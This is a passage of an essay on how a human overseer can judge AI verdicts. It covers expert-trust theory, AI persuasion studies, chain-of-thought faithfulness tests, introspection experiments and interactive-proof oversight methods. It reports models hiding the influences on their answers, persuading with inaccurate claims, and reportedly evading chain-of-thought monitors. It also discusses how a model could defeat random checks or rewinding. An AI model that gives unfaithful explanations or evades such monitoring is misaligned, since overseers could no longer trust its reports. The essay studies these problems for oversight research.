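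Even if Almotahari is right, people can still learn from models. He suggests that models might be like reliable clocks, which give us information but don't tell us things the way a person does. To learn the time from a clock, the manager needs to know that it runs accurately, but she doesn't need it to have any concern for her.

If she treats the model like this, she can't rely on Burge's principle, but she loses little. Goldman imagines a man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. The manager could be in a similar position if the ledger file failed to load and the model produced an audit anyway. She would need to find that out, even if she was entitled to believe the audit at first.

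The lack of anyone to hold responsible is a bigger loss. An accountant who signs off the accounts risks his reputation and perhaps his licence, so he has a reason to check entry 612 again first. A model has no licence to lose, and although its developer has a reputation to protect and might be liable in court, nobody at the developer has looked at this ledger.

### The arguments an expert offers

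Goldman says an expert's argument can justify a novice's belief either directly or indirectly. The justification is direct if the novice can see that the premises are true and support the conclusion. This is usually difficult because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning only experts can tell whether they are true. The manager can check the invoice to see whether entry 612 was a deposit, but she can't tell whether a deposit counts as income.

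An argument justifies a novice's belief indirectly when the way an expert argues is a sign of his expertise. Suppose one expert answers every point his rival makes, and the rival answers none of his. The novice can't judge the answers, but Goldman thinks she can reasonably take this pattern as a sign that the first expert knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on how quickly and smoothly someone replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

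Speed and smoothness are even weaker evidence when the speaker is a model. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), members of the public rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the positions themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p, and a model raised it by about 21p.

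The models' advantage seems to come mostly from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had two four-hour coaching sessions. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

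The listeners were very bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up. The listeners chatted about politics for a median of only 14 minutes, and an overseer with more time and more at stake may well read more critically. The models' effect also mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. But an overseer who has to sign off the same day makes her decision before the effect has had time to fade.

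Fluency is evidence for a claim only if fluent arguments are more common for true claims than for false ones. There is some reason to expect this with people. An accountant needs years to learn to talk easily about deferred income, and learns some accounting along the way. But a model can write just as easily about an entry it has misread, and training on human grades may have rewarded it for sounding competent. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it.

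Citations can mislead in the same way. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports other researchers' finding that citations increased users' trust even when the citations were randomly generated. A citation to an accounting standard is useful to the manager only if she looks it up.

### The agreement of other experts

If one model's word isn't enough, the manager could ask ten, but Goldman warns against simply counting opinions. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows his opinion learns nothing more from theirs.

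Goldman makes the point precisely with Bayesian probability. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' believing it. How strongly their agreement supports H depends on how much likelier it is if H is true than if H is false:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first bracket is what the novice learns from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y always agrees with X, the second bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time but is equally likely to agree whether X is right or wrong.

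Suppose a model gives the right verdict on 95% of faulty ledgers and 95% of sound ones. It is 19 times as likely to flag a faulty ledger as a sound one. If a second model is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, the two are 361 times as likely to both flag a faulty ledger as to both flag a sound one. If the second model is a copy that always gives the same verdict, the ratio stays at 19, however many copies are added.

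Two different models are likely to fall in between. Suppose the second model is wrong 80% of the time when the first is wrong, and right 99% of the time when the first is right. The second model is still right about 95% of the time overall. But the figure for two "wrong" verdicts is only 19 × 0.99 / 0.80, or about 23.5, so the manager learns very little from the second opinion.

Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add evidence. The second expert might have reached his view separately, for example through his own experiment. Or he might have listened to the first expert's reasons, looked for objections and found that they failed. Goldman thinks a novice can often assume some independence among scientists, since they tend to criticise each other's work. She has less reason to assume it among models, which may have learned from much of the same text and had their answers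 graded in similar ways. She can't work out how often models make the same mistakes by counting how many of them agree, because that has to be tested.

### Credentials and certificates

Goldman also sees a human expert's credentials as a form of agreement. The people who award a qualification confirm that the candidate has mastered the methods and basic facts they accept. If those people are known to be experts, it is reasonable to infer that the people they train will be experts too.

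We can learn a lot about a human accountant from a few dozen exam questions, because someone who can answer them has usually learned the basics too. That assumption is less safe for a model, because examiners are unlikely to test for the unfamiliar errors that Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make. Marchal and colleagues would base trust on properties that people can verify: demonstrated competence, falsifiability and good epistemic behaviour.

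In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose a certificate for a single recommendation, for use when nobody can look up the right answer. Suppose a model recommends a laptop over a tablet for college students. The test first repeats the question ten times to see whether the answer changes. It then asks the same thing in other ways, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse. Next it narrows the question, perhaps to engineering students, and finally it asks about broader or related groups, such as high-school students.

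If the model's recommendation changes in the first two steps, it has "no warrant". If it changes only when the question is narrower, the warrant is "conditional", and the user should find out which kind of student is meant. If it changes only for broader or related groups, the warrant is "basic", and the advice holds for college students but may not extend further. A recommendation that stays the same throughout has "strong warrant".

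No human expert would put up with about 30 versions of the same question, and even one who did would remember his earlier answers and try to be consistent. A model can answer each version without seeing its earlier answers, so its consistency is more informative. Vardi and Sedoc tested the certificate on 100 questions with seven models. For all seven, questions with stronger ratings had more agreement among people who had answered them independently, and the correlation was statistically significant for six.

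People can agree on something false, though, and Vardi and Sedoc distinguish warrant from correctness. A strong rating means only that the model didn't reverse its answer in any of the tests. A model that flags round sums would flag entry 612 every time, however the manager worded the question. The certificate can therefore reveal that a model is guessing, but not that it is consistently wrong.

### Interests and biases

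Goldman thinks evidence of bias is often among the easiest for a novice to obtain. He cites an analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can take this into account without knowing any oncology. Hardwig adds that an expert's bias matters more to a layperson than to the expert's peers, who can test his arguments themselves.

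A model can be biased even though it doesn't own shares in the company it audits or need to be rehired next year. Its developer has commercial interests, and training can bias it without anyone intending that. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. Other models wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one that the reward model rated most persuasive, regardless of its accuracy. This made open-source models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive. Across the experiments, which involved nearly 77,000 people, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

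The manager can ask who paid for a drug trial, but she probably can't find out everything that a model's training rewarded. She can, however, give the model the same ledger a thousand times under different company names and see whether the verdict changes, which would be impossible with a human auditor. This test works well for a bias she has thought of but won't reveal others, and comparing several models won't help if they all share the same bias. Goldman raises the same problem for human experts, noting that a novice can hardly detect a bias that affects a whole discipline.

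Human experts may also be less reliable than this comparison suggests. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If he is right, the manager should be more cautious about the accountant, but this gives her no more reason to trust the model.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. To use them, she has to know which of an expert's past answers were right. She can sometimes find out, because a question that only experts can answer now may be easy for anyone to answer later. Few people could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell whether it works after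 the repair. If an expert keeps being right about such things, and there were many possible answers, luck probably doesn't explain it.

Goldman notes that a juror cannot look up an expert witness's record. An overseer can often create a model's record herself, as the company in the ledger example did with 500 old ledgers. A model doesn't get tired, and the overseer can test the exact version she will use.

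Suppose a model checks 10,000 plans written by other AI systems, and 1% of the plans are unsafe. It correctly judges 95% of the unsafe plans and 95% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe plans | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

One plan in 100 was unsafe before the check, compared with about one in 1,900 among the plans that pass. People have to review 590 flagged plans, most of which are safe, but for many purposes this would be an excellent result.

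But people measured the 95% by comparing the model's verdicts with the right answers, so they could only use plans whose safety they could establish. Suppose that 80 of the 100 unsafe plans have faults that people can find with enough effort, and 20 have faults that nobody can find. If the model misses 5% of each group, it passes five unsafe plans in total. If it misses 5% of the first group and all of the second, it passes 24. The test result is the same either way, because none of the 20 could have been in the test.

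Although 24 of the plans that pass are unsafe, 99.7% are safe, so the average still looks reassuring. The second group may also grow if plans become harder to check. If it contains 60 of the 100 unsafe plans, a model that misses all 60 passes 62 unsafe plans in total and still scores 95% on the test. Running the model again doesn't help if it fails on these plans for the same reason each time. Waiting may not help either, because we may discover a plan's fault only when it does harm, whereas we can check the prediction of an eclipse on a known date.

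Human experts also have to answer questions that nobody can check. When an accountant has been right about the entries we could check, we trust him on the others because we assume he used the same knowledge for both. A model with the same record might have used a shortcut that works only on the entries we could check. An engineer who examined the model might find the shortcut before it caused a failure. Most overseers can't do that, but they can ask the model how it reached its answer, which helps only if its explanation is true.

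## Does a model's explanation describe how it reached its verdict?

If the model flagged entry 612 because £40,000 is a round sum, its explanation about deposits is unfaithful. But it is still plausible, because the accounting is sound and fits the verdict. The manager therefore can't tell from reading the explanation whether it is faithful.

People seem to be poor judges of whether a model's explanation describes how it reached its verdict. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people found models' explanations very convincing. But how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped people predict the model's answers to similar questions.

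This matters mainly when the manager uses an explanation to decide which other ledgers to trust the model with, because she can check the accounting however the model arrived at it.

### Reasoning written before the verdict

Many models now write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. An explanation can therefore affect the verdict only if the model writes it first, as when it writes "the customer paid before delivery" and then gives its verdict.

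A chain of thought is therefore more likely to be faithful, but the model may have settled on "wrong" before it wrote the first step. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues tested for this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them, then checking whether the model's answer changed. The answer depended on the written steps considerably more in some tasks than in others.

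Models also produce unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and also when the rivers are swapped. At least one of its explanations probably leaves out whatever led it to say yes both times.

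A model's chain of thought is often better evidence of how it reached its verdict than an explanation it gives afterward, because the model may need to write out some steps to reach the verdict. But the chain of thought may omit steps the model can do without writing them down.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that they know will influence the model and checking whether its explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 and, as Young recounts, showed that cues such as an answer attributed to an expert changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

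Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available:

1. He asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer.
2. He picks one of the wrong options at random and asks again with a hint in its favour, such as that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
3. He keeps the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. A judge, which is another model, decides whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

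The faithfulness rate is the share of kept cases in which the model acknowledges the hint. Without the third step, the test would count a model as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint it had ignored.

The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do clearly better. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed since that study.

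The result also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young had a judge assess whether the reasoning depended on the hint. He also tried a procedure that accepted any chain containing a phrase such as "professor said" and sent only the remaining chains to a panel of models. For the hint about the professor, the acknowledgment rate was 53.9% with the judge and 97.3% with the phrase check and panel. A model can mention that a professor favours option C and then argue for C as if the professor had made no difference, so a reader of that chain learns that there was a hint but not that it decided the answer.

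Young also searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The prompt asked the model only to select an option, so a model that answered just "C" would count as not acknowledging the hint. The results therefore don't establish Young's conclusion that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. Still, an overseer who sees only the final answer will usually not find out about the hint.

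Planting hints reveals only the influences that researchers think to test. A model that always admits to following a professor might never mention that round sums influenced it. The test also becomes less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores every hint gives researchers no cases to examine.

### Predicting the model's other answers

An overseer who understands the model can predict its other verdicts, so researchers can also test an explanation by whether it improves an observer's predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show an observer a question and the model's answer, and ask how the model will answer a slightly different question. The observer predicts once without the model's explanation and once with it. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation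 provides:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose an observer predicts the model's verdicts on 100 ledgers, each slightly different from one she has seen it judge. She gets 70 right without explanations and 79 right with them. She gained 9 of a possible 30, so the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.3. If the explanations are about deposits but the model actually responds to round sums, they might instead lower her score to 64, for an NSG of −0.06 / 0.30, or −0.2.

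Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. In most tasks, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two details, such as the patient's age. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers on average, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. They helped most on questions about diabetes (42.8%) and least on moral dilemmas (6.0%).

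Explanations from the smallest models made every observer predict wrongly about 15% of the time, compared with about 7% for the most advanced models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

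An explanation might help an observer simply because it is a sensible account of the subject. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack, but that about nine tenths of the benefit doesn't depend on it.

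Earlier results were worse. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to predict how two small models would answer yes-or-no questions about unusual scenarios. They gave GPT-4 several kinds of explanation, including the models' own step-by-step accounts, but on average none improved its predictions. The models' own accounts left the average error unchanged for one model and increased it from 0.08 to 0.10 for the other (zero is a perfect prediction).

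Newer models may explain themselves better, but the tests also differ. GPT-4 could learn from ten of the model's answers to similar questions, while the observers in the newer test had only one. An explanation adds less when the observer has already seen how the model behaves. The manager, who has results for 500 old ledgers, may therefore gain less from the model's explanations than the NSG figures suggest.

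Most of this evidence comes from models predicting other models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

### Can models report their own internal states?

A model could explain its verdict faithfully if it had some access to its own processing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

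Even an accurate self-report may not depend on the state it describes. A model can correctly say that it is a neural network because it learned this from its training data. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore requires that the report would have been different if the state had been different. The model also must not have inferred the state from its earlier output, and must register the state internally before reporting it.

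To test this, Lindsey changed the state himself. As a model processes text, it produces many numbers, called activations. He recorded a Claude model's activations on a prompt about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words. This left a pattern associated with dust. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

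With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. After one injection, it denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Even when it was right, it often added details about how the thought felt. Lindsey could not verify these details and thinks the model may have made them up.

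In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, it answered that the word was intended. Its answer depended on its internal state, as a faithful report should, but the second answer was still false because Lindsey had chosen the word.

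Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may only be noticing that something is unusual. They ran Lindsey's test on other models and added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts too. Even when offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, both models failed to tell altered prompts from altered activations. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they don't conclude that models can't introspect.

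*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides some evidence that a model's reports can depend on its internal states. It changed a model's internal states while keeping the text the same, and identified components that affect whether the model reports a change and where it says the change occurred. But a model can also fail to report a state that clearly affects it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a pattern associated with pain into a model, which changed the model's behaviour. The model rarely reported the state more often than in comparison trials, although after training it could name the state without error.

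The manager needs the model to identify which of the many things in a ledger made it flag an entry, which is much harder than naming one word that a researcher has injected.

### Training models to describe themselves

Developers might be able to train models to give better reports, if they can find out what the right reports are. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) knew the right reports because they gave a model preferences that they had chosen at random. They trained GPT-4o to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat, and the researchers decided how much he cared about each of five features, such as ceiling height. They showed the model his choices but not these weights.

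The researchers used new choices to work out how much weight the model actually gave each feature, and asked it in separate conversations to state those weights. The correlation between the stated and actual weights was 0.54, compared with 0.10 for a version without the training on choices. They then trained the model on correct reports for half of the imaginary people and tested it on the other half. The correlation rose to 0.74, so the reports accounted for about 55% of the variation in the actual weights, up from 29%. The training also improved the model's reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't given it.

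Plunkett and colleagues inferred the weights from the model's choices. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, checked some reports by changing what happened inside the model. For example, they gave it the text "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The model had to say whether its answer would change, and to what. In another task, it had to say what would happen to its answer to a multiple-choice question if they removed a hint.

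They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to describe the original, and a Llama model of similar size to do the same. The figures show how often each model got the whole answer right:

| Model describing Qwen3-8B | Replacing activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

If a model could do this reliably for ledgers, the manager could ask it whether it would still flag entry 612 if the sum were £38,417. But she could also change the sum and run the model again, which is how the researchers established the right answers. The trained report would be most useful for influences that nobody has thought of testing, and we have the least evidence that it would be accurate about those. Li and colleagues say that people must check such reports by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

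### People invent reasons too

People also misreport why they did things. Singh and colleagues, citing a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, say that people often confabulate, or make up explanations of their own behaviour without realising it. They add that people who seem to know how well they have memorised something may only be responding to how familiar it feels. An experienced accountant might stop at entry 612 because £40,000 looked odd, then notice the deposit and sincerely say that the deposit made him stop.

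An unfaithful explanation doesn't show that a model is trying to deceive anyone. People are sometimes wrong about themselves too, but we don't ignore everything they say about themselves, and it would be unreasonable to do that with models.

But we can compensate for people's mistakes about themselves in other ways. The manager knows from her own experience that people get tired and don't like to upset clients, so she can suspect these influences even if the accountant doesn't mention them. She has no similar experience that would lead her to suspect a model of responding to round sums. A person who gives a reason also tends to feel bound by it, even if he made it up. If the accountant says that deposits are debts, he will probably look for deposits in the next ledger. In a new conversation, a model may have no record of the reason it gave. GPT-5.2 stopped applying its principle about active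 measures as soon as the men and women changed places.

As Singh and colleagues point out, researchers can observe all of a model's internal computations, but they have to infer what happens in a person's mind from experiments. The computations aren't necessarily easy to understand, but observing them lets researchers test a model's explanation of its reasoning in ways they can't test an accountant's.

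### How far to rely on a chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes how a model's chain of thought relates to its computation from how it relates to the person or program monitoring it. A chain of thought might reflect the computation well but be too long or strange for anyone to follow, or it might omit much of the computation and still reveal that the model is about to do something harmful.

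The overseer learns much more from a chain of thought that mentions a bad reason than from one that doesn't. Suppose a hint decides 20 of every 100 answers, and the model never mentions the hint in the other 80. If the model mentions the hint in 70% of the 20 answers it decided, close to the average in Young's test, 86 chains don't mention it, and the hint decided 6 of those answers, or 7%. At the 25% that Anthropic found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 95 chains don't mention the hint, and it decided 15 of those answers, or 16%. Reading a chain that doesn't mention the hint would then lower the probability that the hint decided the answer only from 20% to 16%.

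How much a model has to write down depends on how much it can do without writing. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) gave models over 30,000 questions without letting them reason in text. GPT-5.5 could answer about half of the questions that would take a person a little over three minutes, and the length of task that leading models can handle this way has doubled roughly every year. Auditing 1,000 entries would take a person far longer than three minutes, so the model probably has to write down some of its work. But a person might need only a minute to judge a single entry, so the model may be able to do that without writing. Its chain of thought could then accurately record which entries it examined without giving the real reason it flagged entry 612.

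OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring of its chain of thought under adversarial conditions. Gizmodo quotes the company's finding of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra does this in ordinary use. It still gives the manager a reason to change the ledger and see whether the verdict changes, instead of relying on what the model writes about entry 612.

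## How much of an argument must the overseer check herself?

An overseer who can check a verdict directly doesn't need to know how the model reached it. But if checking means redoing all the work, the model has saved her no effort. Since the 1980s, computer scientists working on interactive proofs have studied how much less work a checker can do.

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, checks the answers, and accepts or rejects the claim. The procedure is complete if an honest prover can usually get a true claim accepted. It is sound if no prover, however clever or dishonest, has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted. A verifier could achieve completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim. In oversight, the model is the prover and the overseer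 is the verifier.

### Catching a strong liar with random checks

Suppose a model multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, each with 100 rows and 100 columns, and reports the product C. To compute each entry of C, the model multiplies the 100 numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adds the results. C has 10,000 entries, so recomputing them all takes 1,000,000 multiplications.

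In 1977 Freivalds published a check that needs far fewer multiplications. The overseer tosses a coin 100 times and writes the results as a column t of 0s and 1s. She multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times t. The three products take 10,000 multiplications each, 30,000 in total. The two sides always match if C is right and differ at least half the time if C is wrong.

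For example, suppose the correct product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the model reports (4, **5**) and (10, 8). If the coins give t = (0, 1), the correct product gives (4, 8) and the reported one gives (5, 8), so the overseer catches the error. If they give t = (1, 0), both products give (4, 10) and she misses it. She catches the error whenever the second coin gives 1. The same reasoning works for matrices of any size. If the reported product has a wrong entry in some column, changing that column's coin changes the difference between what the correct and reported products give. So whatever the other coins show, she can miss the error for at most one of that coin's two values.

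If the overseer tosses fresh coins for each check, a wrong product passes five checks with probability at most (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. Twenty checks reduce this to less than one in a million and still take only 600,000 multiplications. These bounds hold however capable the model is, because it has to commit to C before the overseer tosses the coins. If it had the results in advance, it could produce a wrong product that passed.

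After twenty checks, the overseer knows that the product is right without having to trust the model. But the checks give her no insight into the result. If, according to the product, a factory will need 400 tonnes of steel, she can rely on the multiplication without knowing why the factory needs so much.

### When a person does the checking

A computer can carry out Freivalds' check perfectly, but people make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts interactive proofs to allow for human error. The researchers aim for "verifiability without transparency", meaning a person can decide whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or the argument for it, without seeing inside the model or reconstructing how it produced its answer.

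Their main example is a conference organiser whose model claims that a schedule has no conflicts:

1. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once.
2. She picks a requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant entries.
3. She compares them with the original records and rejects the claim if the check fails.
4. If it passes, she counts it as evidence and picks again. She accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold that she set in advance, and rejects it if she runs out of rounds first.

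How much evidence a passed check provides depends on two numbers. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and c the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q̄. If the organiser tolerates a probability δ of accepting a false claim, she accepts when the evidence reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that she then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. They also prove that if the model answers adequately with probability at least a in each round, she accepts a true claim with probability at least the product of a × c over all the rounds she needs.

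Suppose an overseer uses Freivalds' check, where q is 1/2, and sets δ at 5%, so the threshold is 20. If she never makes a mistake, each pass doubles the evidence, and five passes bring it to 32. If she carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time, five passes bring it to 19.9, so she needs a sixth. But even if the model answers perfectly, the guaranteed probability of accepting a correct product is then only 0.9⁶, or 53%. More checks protect her against false claims but give her more chances to reject a true one by mistake. They also leave her less time and attention for each check, so c may fall.

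Zhang and colleagues consider a reviewer checking a claim about the product of 20 by 20 matrices, who may accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and reject a true one at most 10% of the time. Given their assumptions about effort and mental load, only a review of exactly five checks is certain to meet both limits. Recomputing the whole product might not meet the 5% limit, because the reviewer might get it wrong about 6% of the time. This comparison depends heavily on the assumptions, since recomputing also meets both limits if it is half as demanding as they assume.

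The method works badly for the schedule. Ten sessions give 100 requirements, and a random draw might have only a 1% chance of finding the one that fails. If the organiser is 90% reliable, the overseer needs 332 passes to reach the threshold, although she could check every requirement once with 100 checks. A clash between two sessions may show up in only one of the possible checks, whereas a wrong entry in a matrix shows up in at least half. A ledger has the same problem as the schedule. If entry 612 is the only bad one, a manager who reads 100 of the 1,000 entries at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

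The organiser can also ask follow-up questions about anything that looks suspicious. But the model's answers may lead her to harmless questions, so each pass is weaker evidence if she draws at random only some of the time. If she draws at random in one round out of five, she needs 1,663 passes.

These guarantees cover one review of one claim. Suppose the model submits a new false claim every time she rejects one, and each has the full 5% chance of passing. If the reviews are independent, the probability that she accepts at least one of 20 false claims is 64%. The method also works only if the claim is definitely true or false and she can carry out the checks, so it can't certify the fuzzy research tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

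Nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the verifier was a second model that chose its own questions and used neither the prescribed random checks nor the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to 198 difficult science questions. Of the answers Haiku accepted without revision, 93.5% were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. But on a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones. Questioning the stronger model seems to have helped only when Haiku could judge the replies.

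### When the claim depends on human judgement

Many claims, such as that a letter is a complaint, depend partly on human judgement. Classic results on interactive proofs assume that someone can write out the whole computation mathematically, so they don't cover these claims. Researchers therefore treat human judgement as an "oracle", a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can see.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how a single model can prove some of these claims without a second model to argue against it. Suppose a model reads 10,000 letters from customers and falsely reports that most are complaints, when only 4,500 are. It has to list its judgement of each letter, and to reach a majority it must misjudge at least 501. A person who rereads 60 letters at random then has more than a 95% chance of catching at least one false judgement. She doesn't have to add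 up the list herself, because the model can prove the total mathematically.

If 4,999 of the letters were complaints, the model would need to misjudge only two to change the result, and the overseer would almost certainly miss both errors. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust, meaning its output stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements change. They cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation, since the output may depend on every judgement being right.

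Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a verdict that one mistake could overturn doesn't mean much. To make tasks more robust, they suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This is reasonable for the letters, but it doesn't help with their example of a long contract in which every passage has to be right. If three people judge each of 10,000 clauses, a model can hide a bad clause by misreporting two of the 30,000 judgements. Random checks are therefore much better at confirming a total than at showing that nothing is seriously wrong, which is usually what a safety reviewer needs to know.

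In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) make these proofs more efficient by rewinding the model between questions, which nobody can do to a human witness. The overseer saves the model's state once it has worked out its answers, asks a question, then restores the saved state before asking another. The restored model has no memory of the first question, so it can't fit its second answer to it. In a test, the verifier needed about 76 judgements to check a computation that used up to 67 million, though a small image classifier supplied the judgements instead of people. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't restore.

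With these methods, a program does most of the checking and the overseer judges only a sample. How much she learns about the subject depends on what is in the sample. Reading 60 letters would give her some idea of what customers are unhappy about, but she would learn nothing about steel from tossing coins.

### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train models to write arguments that are easier to check. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover–verifier game that Kirchner and colleagues ran on grade-school mathematics in 2024. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions and a "sneaky" prover for flawed ones, while training a verifier to tell the two apart. The explanations became easier to check than those of a model trained only to be correct, but the answers were slightly less accurate. Zhang and colleagues add that people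 under time pressure also found the solutions easier to check.

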